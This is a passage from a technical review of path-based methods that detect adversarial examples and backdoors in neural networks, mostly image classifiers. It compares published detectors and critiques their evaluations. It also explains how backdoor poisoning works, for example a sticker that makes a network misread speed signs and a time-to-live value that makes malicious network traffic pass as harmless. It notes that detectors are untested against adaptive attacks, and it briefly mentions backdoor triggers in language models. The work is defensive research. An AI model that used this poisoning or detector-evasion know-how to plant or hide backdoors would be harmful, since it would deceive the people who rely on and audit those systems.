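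Qiu and colleagues reported that their method also detects random noise, with an AUROC of 0.91, and images that the network misclassifies, with an AUROC of 0.86. They see this as widening the method's uses, and a system that only has to flag unreliable predictions can treat attacks, noise and ordinary mistakes alike. But the 0.86 for ordinary mistakes is as high as most of the AlexNet results for untargeted attacks, so an operator can't tell from a low score whether someone has tampered with the image.

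Gan and colleagues similarly include accidental changes from noisy sensors, compression and resizing among the "attacks" that Ptolemy should detect, provided that these cause a wrong prediction. Flagging an unusual image that the network classifies correctly is a false alarm. Half of the images in their tests were adversarial. If instead one image in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector flags 90% of adversarial images and 10% of clean ones, then 10,000 images produce 9 correct alarms and 999 false ones. A new camera or a change of season could raise the number of false alarms without any attack.

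More training images are a partial remedy. Gan and colleagues found that a class path begins to level off after about 100 images, and one can add a new image's path without recomputing the rest. But this leveling off shows only that more images from the same source add little. The path may still not cover images from elsewhere. A class path is also valid only for the weights that produced it. Retraining or fine-tuning may change the contributions for the same image, so one would have to extract the class paths again.

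Adding images can also make adversarial images harder to detect, because a merged path doesn't record how often each connection occurs. A connection that one odd training image used counts as much as one that a thousand images used. If some photographs of a fish include the angler's face, connections that respond to faces may join the path for that fish. An adversarial image that exploits those connections would then look normal. Counting how many training images use each connection would let a detector treat rare ones as more suspicious, but unusual legitimate images would again be the first to be wrongly flagged.

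Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, say that earlier path detectors are slow to profile, perform unevenly across attacks, and had never been tested on noise or out-of-distribution images. Qiu and colleagues had, however, already tested random images. Those are an easy case, since no honest user would submit them. Clear photographs of familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions would be a harder test of whether a class path describes the class or only its training set.

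## Relevance-based paths compared with other path detectors

Neuron Path Coverage, a method from 2022, counts how often each neuron recurs, whereas a merged effective path doesn't record how often each connection occurs. Its paths come from LRP, while effective paths come from activations and weights without any propagated relevance, so comparing the two could show whether relevance helps. Xie, Li and colleagues presented the method in *NPC* to measure how thoroughly a set of test images exercises a network, not to detect attacks. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues turned it into a detector to compare it with effective paths and with their own method.

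### Paths for testing a network

Software engineers judge a set of tests partly by its coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. An early equivalent for neural networks was the share of neurons that the test images activate. A few images can activate every neuron, so a high share doesn't mean the tests are varied.

Xie and colleagues run LRP for the predicted class of every training image. In each layer, they take the neurons with the highest positive relevance until these hold more than a fraction α of the class score. They then sort the images of each predicted class into groups with similar paths, using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Within a group, each neuron $t$ gets a weight:

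$$w_t = \frac{\text{paths in the group that include } t}{\text{all paths in the group}}$$

The group's merged path keeps only neurons with a weight above a threshold β. In a group of 1,000 images with β = 0.8, a neuron on 850 paths is kept, while one on three paths is removed. Grouping preserves neurons that respond to features found in only a minority of a class's images. If a tenth of the cats in the training set are brown, neurons that respond only to brown fur would fall below the threshold among all cats but stay above it in a group of brown cats.

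To measure coverage, Xie and colleagues compare each test image with every merged path of its predicted class, layer by layer, using the Jaccard coefficient. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into 200 equal intervals and calculate the share that contain at least one similarity value. With only five intervals, three images with similarities of 0.15, 0.18 and 0.62 would fall into two of them, for a coverage of 40%. A second version uses differences in activation along the merged path instead of path similarity.

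The first experiment tested whether the paths matter to the network's output by switching off either the neurons on an image's path or all the other neurons.

| Network and images | Neurons on the path | Predictions changed without the path | Predictions changed without the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5-layer network, MNIST | 12.8% | 95.8% | 1.9% |
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 20.9% | 100% | 0% |
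| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet, SVHN | 23.0% | 100% | 2.1% |
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% |

The last column is less striking than it looks, because many neurons outside the path were probably inactive already, and switching off an inactive neuron changes nothing. In a more informative second experiment, Xie and colleagues divided each path into fifths by relevance so that they could remove equal numbers of neurons. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, removing the most relevant fifth changed 97.9% of predictions, and removing the least relevant fifth changed 22.6%. In the 12-layer network, the figures were only 9.1% and 0.6%, even though removing the whole path changed every prediction. Relevance ranked the neurons sensibly in both networks, but the 12-layer network depended little on its top-ranked fifth alone.

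Images of the same class had more similar paths than images of different classes, with average similarities of 0.67 and 0.32 for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, and 0.55 and 0.32 on ImageNet. For handwritten digits, two images of the same digit from different k-means groups had a similarity of 0.38, about the same as two different digits (0.39). Some of this separation is automatic because k-means groups similar paths together, and on ImageNet the grouping didn't raise the similarity within groups at all. For the digits, though, the separation is a good reason not to compare every image with a single path for its class.

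In the experiment closest to detection, Xie and colleagues took 1,000 clean test images and replaced 1% to 10% of them with misclassified or adversarial ones. Coverage usually rose with the number of replacements, and more steadily than six earlier coverage measures did. It also rose when the network's predictions for the test set were spread more evenly over the classes. For the similarity-based version, this correlation was 0.61 for sets of 100 images and 0.87 for sets of 500. These results support using coverage to measure a test set's variety, but a rise in coverage doesn't identify which images are misclassified or adversarial.

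### Searching for neurons that reveal attacks

Zhao and colleagues use "path" in a narrower sense, for a chain with exactly one neuron per layer. In a convolutional layer, the "neuron" is a channel, and its value is the channel's average activation. The chain doesn't have to carry much of the class score. They look for chains whose activations differ between clean and manipulated images, by trial and error:

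1. Pick one neuron at random in every layer.
2. Record the activations of these neurons for all training images of one class, and fit a one-class classifier, which learns where normal examples lie.
3. Apply the classifier to a mixed set of clean and manipulated images, with a threshold that lets 95% of the clean ones pass, and note the share of manipulated images it catches.
4. Swap the neuron in one randomly chosen layer, repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the swap if the share goes up.
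5. Stop after 5,000 swaps.

The classifier encloses the training examples in the smallest possible sphere while allowing a few exceptions. If $v_i$ lists the activations along the chain for image $i$, it solves

$$\min_{R, a, \xi} \; R^2 + \frac{1}{n\nu} \sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert v_i - a \rVert^2 \le R^2 + \xi_i, \quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

where $a$ is the centre, $R$ the radius and $n$ the number of images. Each $\xi_i$ measures how far image $i$ lies outside the sphere, and a smaller $\nu$ makes such exceptions more expensive. In practice, Zhao and colleagues replace the ordinary inner products with a Gaussian measure of similarity, which lets the boundary take more complicated shapes.

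One chain misses some attacks that another catches, so the method runs the search 21 times for each class. A new image goes to the 21 classifiers of its predicted class, which decide by majority vote whether it is an attack. If the classifiers disagree, the image's final score is the median score of those in the majority. Most of the benefit of voting came from the first three chains.

Step 3 requires manipulated images. For CIFAR-10, the main version of the method used 200 images per class from each of five attacks, and the tests used the same five attacks. A second version used only FGSM, which takes a single gradient step.

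### The same attacks with three kinds of path

Zhao and colleagues built merged class paths with LRP and with the effective-path method. To compare these paths fairly with their own chains, they drew 21 random chains, with one neuron per layer, from each merged path and fitted the same one-class classifiers. They also ran the effective-path method with its original similarity test. These are the AUROCs for ResNet-44, a 44-layer network, on CIFAR-10. PGD, like BIM, takes many small gradient steps.

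| Attack | LRP paths, one-class classifier | Effective paths, one-class classifier | Effective paths, original test | Searched chains, FGSM only | Searched chains, all five attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.729 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PGD | 0.982 | 0.983 | 0.791 | 0.984 | 0.998 |
| JSMA | 0.969 | 0.970 | 0.959 | 0.968 | 0.984 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.859 | 0.856 | 0.867 | 0.849 | 0.976 |
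| DeepFool | 0.858 | 0.854 | 0.876 | 0.844 | 0.975 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that their chains are clearly superior, and the last column supports this. But the FGSM-only version, which they report in a separate comparison with other kinds of detector, does no better than the LRP paths against Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool. Across the five networks in the study and the four attacks other than FGSM, the average lead over LRP paths is 0.053 for the main version and 0.006 for the FGSM-only version. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from using examples of the attacks to be detected to choose the neurons.

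The search still has some value. Zhao and colleagues also tested LID, a detector that examines how an image's nearest neighbours are spaced in the hidden layers. When LID learned only from FGSM examples, its AUROC against Carlini–Wagner on this network fell from 0.93 to 0.38. The searched chains' AUROC fell much less, but at least as much as it would have for paths chosen without any adversarial examples.

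With the same classifier, LRP paths and effective paths scored within 0.024 of each other in all 25 combinations of network and attack, so it hardly matters which method picks the neurons for this detector. The comparison is weaker evidence about relevance itself, because the detector runs LRP only on training images, to choose which neurons to monitor, and then reads only the activations of those neurons in a new image. A fuller test would also run LRP on the new image and compare its path with the merged paths of its predicted class, as Xie and colleagues do when they measure coverage. A control with 21 random chains from the whole network would also help, since the LRP chains might do no better.

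Changing the classifier made a much bigger difference than changing the path. With effective paths, the one-class classifier raised the AUROC for FGSM from 0.729 to 0.998. The gain was largest for fooling images, which are meaningless patterns evolved until a network classifies them with high confidence. The original test scored 0.417 on these, worse than chance, and the one-class classifier scored 1.000. The original test checks whether an image stays on the path of its predicted class, and a confidently classified pattern may do so. The one-class classifier uses the size of the activations, which can be abnormal even when the path is normal. However, the original test did slightly better against Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool.

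The comparison may favour the searched chains in two more ways. The clean images in the mixed set and those used to set the final thresholds both came from test data, so the reported results may partly reflect tuning to the test images. The LRP and effective chains were drawn at random, while each searched chain was the best of thousands of attempts. Running the same search inside an LRP path would show whether starting from relevant neurons helps.

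Zhao and colleagues also say their method is faster to set up. They report that extracting one LRP path from VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 takes 9.4 seconds, or about five and a half days for the training set, while 5,000 swaps with their method take 2.7 hours. But their detector needs 21 chains for each of ten classes. If 2.7 hours is the time for one chain, all 210 would take more than three weeks. Xie and colleagues extracted LRP paths for 1,000 images in 35 seconds, using the same type of network and dataset. Their software and hardware were different, but the gap is so large that the 9.4 seconds is probably due more to one implementation than to LRP itself.

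The evaluation includes no adaptive attacks. All five attacks are designed to fool the classifier without taking the detector into account. An attacker who knew the chains would have to keep at most 21 neurons per layer close to their normal values, and nobody has measured how hard that is.

### How many alarms would be real?

AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds, but in use a detector runs at a single threshold. At a threshold that flags 5% of clean images, the searched chains detected 85% of the Carlini–Wagner images on ResNet-44. The FGSM-only version detected 31%, LRP paths 35%, and effective paths with their original test 39%.

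When attacks are rare, most alarms are false, as the example with effective paths showed. More generally, if a share $p$ of all inputs is manipulated, and the detector flags a share $d$ of these and a share $f$ of the clean ones, then the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

If one input in 1,000 is manipulated, only 1.7% of the images that a detector with $d$ = 0.85 and $f$ = 0.05 flags are real attacks, so a reviewer must check about 60 flagged images for each attack found.

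Even if the detector caught every attack, under 2% of its flags would be correct, because almost all of them would come from the 5% of clean images that it wrongly flags. For half the flags to be correct at 85% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.085%. At that rate, the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 would produce eight or nine false alarms, barely enough to estimate the rate. If one input in ten were manipulated, however, 65% of the original detector's flags would be correct. The detector could therefore be useful for screening files already under suspicion but nearly useless on ordinary traffic.

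### SHAP values as a substitute for LRP

Another group of detectors uses a backward measure that resembles LRP relevance but approximates Shapley values. Exact Shapley values take far too long to compute in a large network. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (2023) explains that DeepSHAP estimates them with DeepLIFT, by treating the network's non-linear parts as linear. The paper applies DeepSHAP to a network that estimates the relative position of a spacecraft. To save time, it computes values for the 1,000 neurons of one late layer instead of every pixel of a 720 × 480 image.

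DeepLIFT divides the difference between an image's score and the score of a reference image, so its results can differ from LRP's. In the small network from the first section, with inputs of 2, 1 and 1, LRP divides class A's score of 12 into 9 for h1 and 3 for h2. If the reference has inputs of 1, 1 and 1, its score is 9, and DeepLIFT assigns the whole difference of 3 to h1 because h2 has the same activation in both cases. A neuron that LRP puts on the path could therefore be missing from a SHAP path. The reverse is also possible, because a neuron that is silent for the image but active for the reference can have a non-zero SHAP value.

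Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, trained a neural network to recognise adversarial images from the SHAP values of a classifier's internal layers. They reported high accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including on attacks not used in training. *DeepSHAP Summary for Adversarial Example Detection*, a 2023 workshop paper, turned this into a path method. The method computes SHAP values layer by layer, selects the neurons with high values as critical, and records them in a bitmap, much like the bit strings in Ptolemy. The detector uses this bitmap instead of the SHAP values.

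In preliminary tests on CIFAR-10, the bitmap gave better accuracy than the full SHAP values of one or several layers. It did about as well as the SHAP values of all layers and took much less computation. So a list of the critical neurons seems to contain most of the information this kind of detector needs. This is consistent with the large differences between classifiers in the 2025 comparison, because a trained detector can learn which combinations of critical neurons are unusual, while the original effective-path test only measures overlap.

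### Paths made of activations

Three more recent methods don't use relevance. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the simplest in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* They average the activations of all training images of a class after each block of the network, and call the sequence of averages the class's feature path. For a new image, they compute the cosine similarity with each class's average at each block and combine the results into one score per class. A clean image should stay close to one class throughout, while an adversarial image starts near its true class and ends near another, so its highest score should be lower.

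On CIFAR-10, with 10,000 clean images and 10,000 adversarial images from AutoPGD, a self-tuning version of PGD, the method caught 80.3% of the adversarial images on ResNet-20. On ResNet-18, its detection accuracy was 82.8%. Sun and colleagues say the method needs no prior information about attacks, but they set the threshold to best separate the scores of clean and adversarial images.

They also tried to recover the true class of flagged images by having three middle blocks vote for the class with the most similar average. On ResNet-20, this raised accuracy on adversarial images from 4.9% to 44.2%, which fits the finding in AEVis that adversarial paths join the wrong class late in the network. But accuracy on clean images fell from 92.0% to 82.8%. Because images that pass the detector keep their original label, the detector must have flagged at least 9% of the clean images. At that rate,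 if one input in 1,000 were manipulated, at most about 1% of the flags would be correct.

In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) group the activations of each chosen layer into a few clusters and describe an image by its nearest cluster at each layer, which gives a path such as 2→5→1. To test whether such paths show what a network has learned, they trained a network to tell cats from dogs on images in which cats usually had a red patch and dogs a blue one. Its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54% when the patch colours were random. The paths also reflected this false cue, as 4,576 of the 4,578 images on one path had a blue patch and 4,567 of the 4,572 on another had a red one.

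A path described by only a few cluster numbers loses a lot of information. On a task with five hair colours, a separate model given only the path reproduced 81% of the network's predictions, or about 90% when the last layer had more clusters.

To detect unusual inputs, Kroeger and Bindschaedler group six summary statistics per layer, such as the mean and the maximum activation, into clusters and flag images whose path is rare in the training data. They tested this on unfamiliar images and random noise, not on adversarial examples. The average AUROC was 0.97 with each of three training datasets. On CIFAR-10, simply flagging images whose highest class probability was low scored 0.72. One of the seven sets of unfamiliar images came from the collection they had used to choose the number of clusters, which may have raised the average slightly. The tests also used small networks with few classes.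 When Kroeger and Bindschaedler traced a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier, on ImageNet, the 1,000 most common paths covered only 47% of the images. A rare path would be weaker evidence of a problem there, because so many ordinary images have one.

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses the most elaborate record of a network's activity, which it turns into a graph. Each channel or neuron whose activation exceeds a threshold becomes a node, with summary statistics of its activation attached. The edges carry the network's weights. A graph neural network, which combines information from neighbouring nodes, then learns to separate the graphs of clean and adversarial images.

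Ben Hmida and colleagues trained their detector for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 800 clean and 800 adversarial images per attack, and tested it on 200 of each. Across six attacks, its AUROC ranged from 0.994 to 1.000, and it caught 89% to 99% of adversarial images at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, about ten times the limit that Sun and colleagues used. This higher limit probably made detection easier.

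In a harder test, the detector was trained on attacks that use the network's gradients and tested on attacks that don't, or the reverse. The AUROC stayed above 0.997. This is better evidence than tests on the types of attack used in training, but the reported percentages are all consistent with a test set of 30 clean and 30 adversarial images, which would be too few to measure a low false-alarm rate.

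Ben Hmida and colleagues also compare their detector, NeuroTrace, with CIGA, a 2024 method that builds graphs from the neurons LRP identifies as important. NeuroTrace detected 99.75% of PGD images and CIGA 90.09%. They attribute the difference to NeuroTrace's richer graph, which includes neurons that LRP would discard. But the detectors were also trained differently, because CIGA uses one-class classifiers while NeuroTrace learns from adversarial examples. NeuroTrace's figures for the three gradient-based attacks match those of the version trained on all six attacks. As in the 2025 comparison, the result doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the choice of path and how much from the detector's training.

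It isn't clear how much the graph structure contributes, either. The graphs averaged 2,330 nodes for each of the three attacks with published graph sizes, and the edge weights are the same for every image, so the detector may rely mostly on the activation statistics at the nodes. Ben Hmida and colleagues leave experiments that would separate these factors to future work, along with tests of adaptive attacks. Building one graph for ResNet-20 took them 16 to 21 seconds, so they recommend the current version for examining inputs after the fact.

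## Backdoored networks: tracing the path a trigger uses

A detector for adversarial examples takes the network as given and checks whether an image passes through it in the usual way. A backdoor attacker alters the network itself. Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022), in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, note that adversarial attacks target a finished network, while poisoning happens before training. In the standard poisoning attack, the attacker adds a trigger to some training images and labels them as a target class, so the network learns to treat the trigger as evidence for that class.

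Unlike an adversarial perturbation, which usually has to work on only one image, a trigger has to work on many, so training may give it its own stable path. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) cites earlier findings that backdoored networks have unexpectedly high activations at certain neurons, which is evidence for such a path.

The usual path of the target class may also be contaminated if a defender builds class paths from the poisoned training set, because the triggered images count as correctly classified members of that class. A merged effective path keeps every connection that even one member image used, so a triggered image would later look normal. Neuron Path Coverage drops rare neurons, but its grouping step could restore them, since triggered images might well form their own group.

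### Testing a network or flagging an input

A detector that flags inputs checks each image as it arrives, so it can catch a backdoor only when the attacker uses the trigger. A model test checks the whole network once, before anyone relies on it, and usually without an example of the trigger. Because it runs only once, the test can take many minutes, and a false alarm leads to one rejected network instead of a steady stream of rejected images. But it doesn't identify the malicious inputs. *NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019), an early model test, looks for backdoors by measuring how sparse, smooth and persistent a network's explanation heatmaps are.

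Schulth and colleagues used LRP itself to find poisoned images in a training set. They put a small yellow-green sticker on some 50 km/h traffic signs and relabelled them as 80 km/h. They made an LRP map for each image in the 80 km/h class and split the maps into two groups with k-means. Their distance measure ignores where the relevant pixels lie, so the sticker could be anywhere in the image.

When 5% to 33% of the class was poisoned, this method sorted over 99% of the images correctly, compared with 58% to 95% when applied to hidden activations. With 2% poisoned, it found none of the poisoned images and put 46% of the clean ones in the wrong group, although the backdoor still worked every time. The defender must also already know which class to suspect.

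### From the benign path to the trojan path

In *CatchBackdoor*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed a model test that searches for the trigger's path. They call a backdoored network "trojaned", the path that produces the attacker's label the "trojan path", and the path they extract for an ordinary input the "benign path".

They don't use LRP. Their "contribution" of neuron $n$ is the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the neuron's activation $\varphi_n$, averaged over the feature map in a convolutional layer:

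$$\xi_n(x) = \frac{\partial L(x, y)}{\partial \varphi_n(x)}$$

The loss is high when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. A neuron therefore has a large positive contribution if making it more active would push the network away from the correct label. In the small network with hidden neurons h1 and h2, the contributions for class A are about −0.005 for h1 and 0 for h2. So h2 ranks above h1, although LRP gives h1 three times as much relevance. Even the benign path therefore describes how the prediction could change rather than the evidence behind it. This may help find a backdoor, because a neuron that is inactive on clean images can still have a large gradient.

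The search borrows from fuzzing, in which software testers feed a program many altered inputs to provoke errors:

1. Give the network a clean image or random noise, and take the few neurons with the largest contributions in each layer, leaving out the fully connected layers. Together they form the benign path.
2. Push up the contributions of the neurons on the path, find the new path, and repeat for a set number of rounds.
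3. In each layer, now including the fully connected ones, keep the neurons that appeared most often over all the rounds. These form the estimated trojan path.
4. Compute the gradient of this path with respect to the pixels, and add the resulting pattern, usually at half strength, to the starting image.
5. Do this for many starting images and classify the results. If more than half receive the same label, treat the network as backdoored.

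In one example, the researchers planted a backdoor in LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, that made it classify digits with the trigger as 9. They started a search from an image of a 0. By the eighth round, the strongest neuron in the fifth layer had changed, but the network still predicted 0. After 30 rounds, the strongest neuron in every layer was the same as for a real triggered image, and the network predicted 9. Another search started from random noise that the network initially classified as a 2, and it reached the same top path.

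In a wider comparison on LeNet-5, the overlap between the recovered path and the real one levelled off at about 0.6 after 35 rounds. At an overlap of 0.6, two paths of equal size share three quarters of their neurons.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether such paths control predictions. They silenced the top path for an image's class and inserted the values from another class's path. The network then classified between 86% and 97% of 500 digit images as the other class. Paths made of random neurons produced the chosen class only about 10% of the time. Several of the earlier path studies lacked such a control.

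### Results by type of trigger

The main results are label change rates, the share of recovered test images to which the network gives the suspected target label. They don't measure the share of backdoored networks detected. These are the rates for VGG-16 on ten ImageNet animal classes, with an older method, Neural Cleanse, for comparison:

| Type of attack | CatchBackdoor | Neural Cleanse |
| --- | --- | --- |
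| Pixel or patch pattern (2 attacks) | 79.4–90.2% | 76.2–81.4% |
| Blended into the image (4 attacks) | 71.4–77.8% | Not detected |
| Tied to particular neurons (3 attacks) | 77.6–88.4% | 51.2–57.2% |
| Designed to evade detectors (2 attacks) | 54.8% and 79.0% | Not detected |

Jin and colleagues report that CatchBackdoor detected every backdoored network in this comparison. However, the 54.8% average is close to the 50% threshold, so CatchBackdoor would miss that attack if the threshold were slightly higher.

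A test on 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks gives a better idea of accuracy, though the backdoored ones came from only three of the eleven attacks. At thresholds between 40% and 60%, the reported AUROC was usually above 0.9. For a yes-or-no verdict, AUROC is the average of two shares: the backdoored networks classified correctly and the clean networks classified correctly.

Large triggers are a problem for methods that look for a small patch. On AlexNet, with images of 32 × 32 pixels, Neural Cleanse failed once the trigger measured 10 × 10. CatchBackdoor's rate fell from 93.6% for a 3 × 3 trigger to 70.2% for a 22 × 22 trigger, which covers almost half the image. CatchBackdoor also worked without clean images, averaging about 73% over three networks and four attacks when it started from random noise.

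The method assumes one trigger and one target label. It missed Marksman, an attack that can target any class, probably because a network backdoored this way has several trojan paths. It was also weaker on some attacks that leave the training labels correct. Against one of these on LeNet-4, it reached 82.0%, while another detector, K-Arm, reached 86.8%.

Jin and colleagues designed two attacks against their own method, one that evened out the neurons' contributions and one that imitated the contributions seen with clean images. The attacks lowered the rate on VGG-16 only from about 90% to 85%. The first wasn't a very demanding test, though, because it constrained just a few neurons in one layer.

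The CatchBackdoor paper also tests 200 downloaded networks that classify faces by age or gender. CatchBackdoor and two other methods flagged the same three as suspicious, but nobody knows whether anyone had tampered with them. A network trained on ordinary data can learn a spurious cue that works like a trigger, and the test can't distinguish such a cue from a planted backdoor.

### Removing a trigger from an intrusion detector

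A path might also show which connections to cut. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, using a neural network that separates malicious from harmless computer traffic. It is fully connected, not convolutional, with 121 inputs, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights. Each input summarises some property of a connection between computers.

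Their dataset had about 1.9 million simulated records, and they trained the network on about 1.2 million of them. They put a trigger in 1% of the records, half malicious and half harmless, and labeled the malicious ones "harmless". The trigger was a value of 66 for the maximum time-to-live, a counter that limits how far a packet can travel. In clean records, this value was between 62 and 64.

To find the trigger, they measured each input's contribution by multiplying the input by its gradient. In a ReLU network, this gives the same result as the basic LRP rule, so the measure is closer to relevance than CatchBackdoor's. They then clustered the records that the network had classified as harmless by these contributions. The maximum time-to-live was the input whose average contribution differed most between the two resulting clusters. It was 66 in all 3,233 records in the smaller cluster, but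 in only three records in the larger one.

The method uses hidden paths only at the removal stage. An active path here consists of the connections between neurons that are not silent for a given record. Without any ranking, the path in the small network from the first section would be the whole network, because every neuron there is active. Høyheim and colleagues kept the paths that occurred more than 50 times in a cluster. They then set to zero the weights leading from the suspicious input into the trigger cluster's paths, which requires no retraining.

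They repeated the experiment with a trigger made of two inputs, the maximum and minimum time-to-live. The table shows how often the network recognised malicious traffic:

| Trigger | Malicious traffic | Before removal | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One input | Without the trigger | 91.34% | 90.91% |
| One input | With the trigger | 5.19% | 90.91% |
| Two inputs | Without the trigger | 90.91% | 90.91% |
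| Two inputs | With the trigger | 0.00% | 90.48% |

The removal worked against these triggers, but it is less clear that tracing paths was necessary. Cutting every weight from the suspicious input might have worked just as well, and would be a useful control. The value 66 also never occurred in clean data, so a simple check of the input's range would have found it. The contributions separated the two groups less well in the second experiment, where 430 of the 3,573 triggered records that the network classified as harmless ended up in the larger cluster.

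Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single synthetic dataset, planted the backdoors themselves and did not compare their approach with other methods. The approach requires data that contain the trigger, and a person has to judge whether an unusual cluster reflects a backdoor or an ordinary correlation. They think it could be extended to convolutional networks. Removing a backdoor would be harder there because the network applies the same weights across the image, so cutting the weights that respond to a trigger in one corner would also change how it processes the rest of the image.

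A defence that disables a known trigger may leave the backdoor usable. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found image classifiers in which the original trigger no longer worked after a defence, but different patterns still activated the same backdoor over 90% of the time.

### A trigger that depends on the rest of the image

Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues (2024) argue in *Xplain* that existing explanation methods miss how a trigger combines with other features. In their example, a patch in the top right corner makes a network classify a tree as a forest. When the patch moves to the bottom right, the network correctly predicts "tree" again, but the explanation methods still mark the patch as important.

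Earlier evidence suggested that pixel maps show triggers poorly. *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) tested seven methods, not including LRP, on 36 backdoored networks, and six failed to mark the whole trigger. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) adds that an image's own features can mask a trigger that overlaps them. An attacker can also train a network so that a trigger changes the prediction but not the Grad-CAM map, as examples in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) show.

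The "path" in Xplain is not a chain of neurons. It is the series of images that Integrated Gradients uses, which runs from a baseline $x'$, often a black image, to the actual image $x$. Kumari and colleagues add noise in proportion to each pixel's value and include the baseline a second time:

$$p(\alpha) = x' + \alpha \left( x' + \alpha \left( x - x' + g(x) \right) \right), \qquad g(x) = x + \text{noise} \times x$$

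The method averages the gradients at points $p(\alpha)$ along the path as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, then multiplies the average by $x - x'$. The noise is supposed to weaken the dependence between pixels and keep the gradients from vanishing where the score has levelled off. The second baseline is meant to make the result depend less on the user's choice of baseline.

With a black baseline, however, the series ends at a noisy image about twice as bright as the original. Kumari and colleagues also say that the attributions sum to the change in score along the path. But for a linear score with no bias and no added noise, the formula gives a sum of $F(x)$, while the score changes by $2F(x)$.

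In tests on three ResNets, Xplain did better than Integrated Gradients and three variants of it on all four measures. On ResNet-152, it scored 55.9% for restoring the most important pixels first, compared with 42.8% for the next best method. For deleting them first, where lower is better, it scored 10.7% against 11.5%. These results show that Xplain ranks pixels well, but the tests didn't measure how well it finds triggers.

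The trigger tests included a network in which a decoy patch produced the attacker's label in 0.02% of images and the true trigger produced it in 98.35%. In another network, two patches produced the label in only 2.42% and 3.39% of images separately, but in 98.94% together. Kumari and colleagues report that the other methods gave the decoys too much weight and that only Xplain identified the relationship between the two patches. They judged this mainly from the maps and give no detection rate. They also score how similarly pairs of pixels affect the attributions, but two pixels can have similar effects without acting together.

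### Does the criticism reach hidden neurons?

Suppose $t_1$ and $t_2$ are 1 when the first and second patch are present and 0 otherwise. One neuron computes $\max(0, t_1 + t_2 - 1)$, so it needs both patches. Another computes $(t_1 + t_2)/2$, so each patch adds 0.5. When both patches are present, both neurons output 1, and Integrated Gradients and the z-plus rule give each patch half the credit for both neurons. When only one patch is present, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.5.

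A relevance trace of one image therefore has the same weakness as a pixel map, because it divides credit among the parts without showing whether they are needed together. But a trace through hidden neurons shows where the signals meet, so one can remove one patch and check whether the neuron there stops activating. The criticism applies more directly to the clustering in the intrusion detector, which uses one contribution per input and separated the two-input trigger less well.

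CatchBackdoor partly allows for combinations, because it keeps several neurons per layer. Against one attack designed to evade detectors, keeping three neurons per layer gave a label change rate of over 65%, while keeping only one wasn't enough for a high rate. But the method still scores neurons one at a time, and it reports a backdoor only if the recovered pattern works on more than half of the starting images, so it could miss a trigger that only works beside a tree.

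A neuron that responds to the trigger doesn't necessarily cause the network to predict the attacker's label. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that some internal features in language models detected a trigger almost perfectly but had little effect on the behaviour.

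## Attacks Meet Interpretability: a detector re-tested by others

Most path detectors have been tested only by the people who built them or by the builders of a rival. AmI is an exception, because outsiders re-ran its released code to see whether it worked. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) proposed AmI as a detector for face recognition.

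An adversarial photograph of a face leaves the eyes, nose and mouth almost unchanged. Tao and colleagues reasoned that if the network now identifies the face as a different person, it must be relying on something other than these features. AmI therefore runs a second copy of the network that amplifies neurons tied to facial features and dampens the others. It flags the image if the two copies identify different people.

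### Finding the neurons for a nose

AmI selects neurons by intervention rather than by propagating relevance. To find the neurons for the nose, Tao and colleagues pasted other people's noses onto a face and noted which neurons changed by more than the median for their layer. They then pasted the original nose onto other faces and noted which neurons changed by no more than the median. A neuron that passes both tests is a "witness" for the nose. The second test removes neurons that respond to any change in the face.

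They repeated this for each eye and the mouth, using ten training images and a majority vote. In VGG-Face, a widely used face-recognition network, each feature had fewer than 20 witnesses per layer, out of 64 to 4,096 neurons, with AmI counting a whole channel as one neuron. Using only the witnesses, a small separate model predicted whether a feature was present with 93.5% to 99% accuracy on photographs from the VGG Face collection. This shows that the witnesses carry information about the feature, but not that the network uses them to identify people.

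In the second copy of the network, a witness with activation $v$ gets the new value

$$v' = \epsilon v + \left(1 - e^{-\frac{v - \min}{\beta \sigma}}\right) v$$

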